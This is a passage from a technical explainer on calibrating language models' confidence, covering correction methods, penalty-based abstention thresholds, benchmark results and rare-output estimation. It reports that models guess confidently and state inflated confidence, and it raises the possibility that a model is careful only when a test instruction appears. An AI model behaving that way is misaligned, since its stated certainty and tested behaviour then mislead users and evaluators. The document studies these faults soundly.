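| Stated, base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability, same model | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, same model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after correctness and Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same with either reward, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

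This comparison used uncorrected token probabilities. On HotpotQA they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the trained numbers did, so binning or Platt scaling on held-out questions might have removed much of their calibration error. The case for the trained numbers is stronger on the other datasets, where they also separated right answers from wrong ones better. An ECE of 0.21 is still high.

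Unlike softmax probabilities, the confidences a model states are also not guaranteed to add up to 1. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same question, the stated confidences added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar data. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Choosing a correction

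The choice depends mainly on what a user can read from the model and how many labelled examples are available.

| Situation | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for a short list of answers, few labels | One temperature, applied only to the listed answers |
| The same, with thousands of labels and some answers consistently too probable | Vector scaling, or matrix scaling with a penalty on large changes |
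| No probabilities, but repeated sampling is affordable | The share of responses that agree, corrected by Platt scaling or binning |
| One response per question | A stated number, corrected in the same way |
| Access to the weights and many labels | Fine-tuning with log loss, or with a reward that includes the Brier score |

Fitting even one parameter accurately takes a fair number of labels. For the model that assigns 0.9 to one of two answers on every question and is right 75% of the time, the 95% interval for the best temperature runs from about 1.4 to 3.4 with 100 labelled questions, and from about 1.8 to 2.3 with 1,000. Binning needs more data because it estimates a separate accuracy for every bin, so Platt scaling is usually safer with a few hundred labels.

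If the questions are likely to change, a random split of the labelled examples will overstate how well any correction works. A better test is to leave out one whole subject or source, fit the correction on the others and measure calibration on the one left out. If the best temperature varies widely between subjects, and the system can identify each question's subject, each subject can have its own temperature. Otherwise, labelling a few hundred of the new questions will probably help more than fitting a more elaborate correction to the old ones.

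## Using calibration to decide when to rely on a model

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. A model should answer above that threshold and decline below it. A person deciding whether to accept a model's answer can apply the same rule. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points instead of 3, the threshold is $k/(1+k)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

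The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A model that assigns 0.8 to its answers but is right only 60% of the time passes the threshold and loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6. Underconfidence also lowers the score. A model that assigns 0.7 to answers that would be right 90% of the time declines to give them, and forgoes an average of 0.6 points per question. A calibration error affects the score only if it moves the probability across the threshold, so assigning 0.99 instead of 0.8 makes no difference here. It would make a difference with a penalty of 9, which raises the threshold to 0.9.

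The score for declining can be above or below zero. If an expert who is always right can take over for a deduction of 0.1 points, passing the question on earns 0.9, so the model should answer only when $4p - 3$ exceeds 0.9, which requires $p$ above 0.975. If nobody else can help and declining loses a full point, the threshold falls to 0.5.

### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

Two models can both be right 60% of the time while one reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer and the other reports 0.6. Under the rule above, the first loses 0.6 points per question on average, while the second declines to answer and loses nothing.

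Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and any guess helps. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the rest. Guessing adds about 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same guesses would lower its score from 60 to −20.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. They argue that developers who compete on such tests produce models that guess when unsure, which would help explain why false statements survive post-training. Their survey shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much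 of the guessing the incentive causes.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that counts wrong answers as well as right ones. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right, which implies that it answered about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. The table shows these results under three penalties.

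| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. The last row is hypothetical, and a model prompted with the higher penalty might have declined to answer more often.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose instructing the model, in each question, to answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$, and stating that a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For $t = 0.75$ the loss is 3 points, although their paper prints 2. Some exams for people already work this way, including the Indian engineering entrance exam JEE, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

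If the penalty is unstated, a model that often declines to answer and one that often guesses can each score higher, as in the table. Once the penalty is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to decline whenever the chance of being right is below $t$. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check it by repeating the questions with different values of $t$, without asking the model for a numerical confidence or adding up the probabilities of different wordings. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt stated penalties, because a few separate tests for false statements would have little influence against dozens that reward guessing.

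They concede that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that the labels "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and the difference between small and serious errors. A single threshold also tests little of a model's calibration, since a model that confuses a confidence of 0.76 with one of 0.99 loses no points at $t = 0.75$.

A more serious objection is that a model could learn to be careful only when the instruction appears, and keep guessing confidently in ordinary conversation. The test would then measure an ability that users rarely see. Guessing is also the right policy for some tasks. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding thresholds to SWE-bench, a test in which models repair software and a program checks the repair. A developer who runs such checks before accepting a repair loses only computing time on a failed attempt, so a low threshold suits that use,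 but not one where nobody checks the repair.

One mainstream ranking has taken a step in this direction without stating a threshold. In its Intelligence Index v5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding false answers. If $a$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $b$ the share it declines, the two parts contribute roughly

$$10a + 5\,\frac{b}{1-a}.$$

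If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and declines 20%, one more guess raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 0.77. For a model with 20% right, 40% wrong and 40% declined, the threshold is about 0.48. The index discourages wild guessing, but the implied penalty depends on the model's own results.

### What current benchmarks measure

Calibration tests can use token probabilities, repeated samples or confidence stated in words, and their results are not comparable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated confidence was better calibrated than its log-probabilities, so a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

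The best-known figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that tests *stated confidence*. It asks each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, a method it takes from the makers of SimpleQA. Its *root-mean-square calibration error* squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. The earlier example of 1,000 predictions, with an ECE of 0.08, would score 0.092. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard includes these results for models available by May 2026:

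| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |

When the test first appeared, accuracy was below 10% and calibration errors were above 80%. Much of the fall in calibration error since then may come from higher accuracy rather than better judgement of uncertainty. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 85% when it is right 5% of the time, and 45% when it is right 45% of the time. Comparing models of equal accuracy is therefore more informative. Another model on the leaderboard, with 46.5% accuracy, has a calibration error of 20%, compared with 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

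The choice of questions also inflated the early calibration errors. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model has confidence 0.8 on 100 questions and misses 20. If the test keeps only those 20, the model's confidence is still 0.8 but its accuracy is 0. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not used to select the questions.

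Mistakes in the answer key also make a model look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, which cut Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74% to 45%.

Other tests of stated confidence use different measures. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing on four-option questions and stating 25% confidence. A human tester scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies the calibration error measure from Humanity's Last Exam to proofs in theoretical computer science, asking each model how likely a checker is to accept its proof. With its 398 problems in bins of 40, a perfectly calibrated model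 with confidence near 0.7 would still show an error of about 7% by chance.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In the part of the test with buried evidence, 120 of the 167 wrong answers had ratings above 80. That figure does not by itself show miscalibration, because a calibrated model that always states 90 would have all its wrong answers above 80. Answers rated 90 to 100 were right far less often than their ratings implied, which is stronger evidence of miscalibration.

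The Decision Index tests *probabilities that the model returns for each option*, which are closer to the token probabilities of the earlier sections. It covers decision models, which choose from a fixed list, for example to send a customer's message to the right team. If $c$ is the probability of the chosen option and $a$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, Artificial Analysis scores each question as

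$$50\,\bigl(1 + a - (c-a)^2\bigr).$$

This is the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, moved to a scale from 0 to 100. Because it averages over all thresholds, as described earlier, it avoids the weakness of testing only one. But averaging also means that miscalibration lowers the score only slightly. The model that reports 0.8 and is right 60% of the time scores 66, and reporting 0.6 instead would raise its score only to 68. Most of the differences in such scores will therefore reflect accuracy. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the top two decision models, Drex Max v1.1 and GLiDE v1.2, an overall score of 73.

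Part of that index tests coherence across prompts. It rewords 120 questions, for instance by reordering the options or negating a yes-or-no question, and measures how far the probabilities move. The model described earlier, whose probabilities for a wet and a dry day added up to 1.3, would lose points on this test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on easy questions with repeated attempts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four prompts in a related family. Four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed 89% of the time, so having to succeed four times accounts for most of the drop. The test measures consistency rather than calibration, because it does not compare success with any stated or estimated confidence.

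### Groups and new data

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular groups of questions. Suppose a model has confidence 0.8 on every medical question, and is right on 95% of those in English and 65% of those in another language. If the two groups are equally common, overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, the model averages 0.8 points on English questions and −0.4 on the others. Answering everything therefore averages 0.2 points per question, while answering only the English questions and abstaining on the rest averages 0.4.

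The result also depends on the mix of languages. If nine in ten questions now come in the other language, accuracy falls to 68% and each answer loses 0.28 points on average, even though the model has not changed. Checking each group separately would reveal the problem but requires more data. With 25 answers in a group, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is 8 percentage points, so an error of 15 percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

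*ConfidenceBench* gives a real example of calibration errors that differ by group. On questions whose answers nobody could know, models tended to state 25% confidence, the level of a pure guess, although they were right much more often. In an overall average, such underconfidence can cancel out overconfidence on other questions.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual multiple-choice question right. The trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it tracked consistency, meaning how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. Consistency is often a reasonable guide to accuracy, but it fails when a model repeats the same misconception every time. Good calibration on familiar questions is therefore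 weak evidence that a model's confidence will be low on errors it makes consistently in a new field.

### Outputs too rare to observe

Some failures matter even at a probability of one in a million, because a system that handles a billion requests would produce about a thousand of them. Ordinary testing cannot measure such probabilities. If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A thousand tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.3%, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million such tests.

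*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) made this a research problem of its own. It studies how often a model that always writes its most probable token would produce a particular token over random inputs from a known source. The softmax determines the model's output for any one input, so the unknown is how many inputs produce that token. Plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

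*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Its method breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It scores inputs, sets a series of rising thresholds, and estimates what fraction of the inputs that reach one threshold also reach the next. If a tenth pass at each of six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million, but each step only has to measure a probability of one in ten. An earlier method transformed the model's internal activations to make them uncorrelated, then treated them as independent. They are not fully independent, and the paper finds that assuming they are tends to make the estimates for rare events too high.

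Estimates of very small probabilities need a different score because the Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in them. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of one in a thousand is a thousand times too high, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.000001. The paper proposes a family of proper losses designed for very small probabilities.

These methods are at an early stage, and one of the paper's examples is a single-layer transformer. An estimate also holds only for the assumed source of inputs. Someone who deliberately searches for a harmful output will supply different inputs, and may find one far more often than estimated.

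### Ranking or calibration

Many practitioners care less about whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time than about whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. The next table partly supports this priority. In it, a model is right on 90% of one half of its questions and 50% of the other half, and the penalty is again 3.

| Reported confidence in the two halves | Rule | Points per question |
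|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.95 | Answer above 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | Answer above 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | Answer above 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | Answer above 0.75 | 0.30 |

The scores in the first two rows are badly miscalibrated but rank the halves correctly, so a better cut-off does as well as calibrated scores would. The scores in the third row are calibrated but useless for this decision. Anyone with past results can find the better cut-off. Husain and Saha (2026) advise doing so in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, because the default of 0.5 can waste much of a decision model's performance.

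Poor ranking is harder to repair. *GRACE* (2025) compared models with people in a quiz where clues appear one at a time and players must decide when to answer. Even the strongest models were less confident than people when right and more confident when wrong. Raising or lowering all the confidences would fix one of these faults but worsen the other.

Ranking answers by reliability is enough when the decision depends only on their order. A team that can review only 50 of 1,000 answers should review the 50 ranked least reliable, whatever their exact confidence scores. Ranking is also enough for picking the best of several solutions, or for a filter when every error does the same fixed amount of harm and there are enough labelled cases to set the cut-off.

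Calibration is needed when the consequences of an error vary from case to case. An assistant might answer a question about a film at a confidence of 0.5 but one about a drug dose only at 0.99, and a cut-off tuned on film questions doesn't show where to set the one for doses. Calibration is also needed when a person reads the confidence directly, when a system chooses between models by comparing their confidences, or when someone has to plan for mistakes. If 1,000 answers each have a calibrated confidence of 0.98, the user should expect about 20 errors, which can't be estimated from a ranking of the answers alone.
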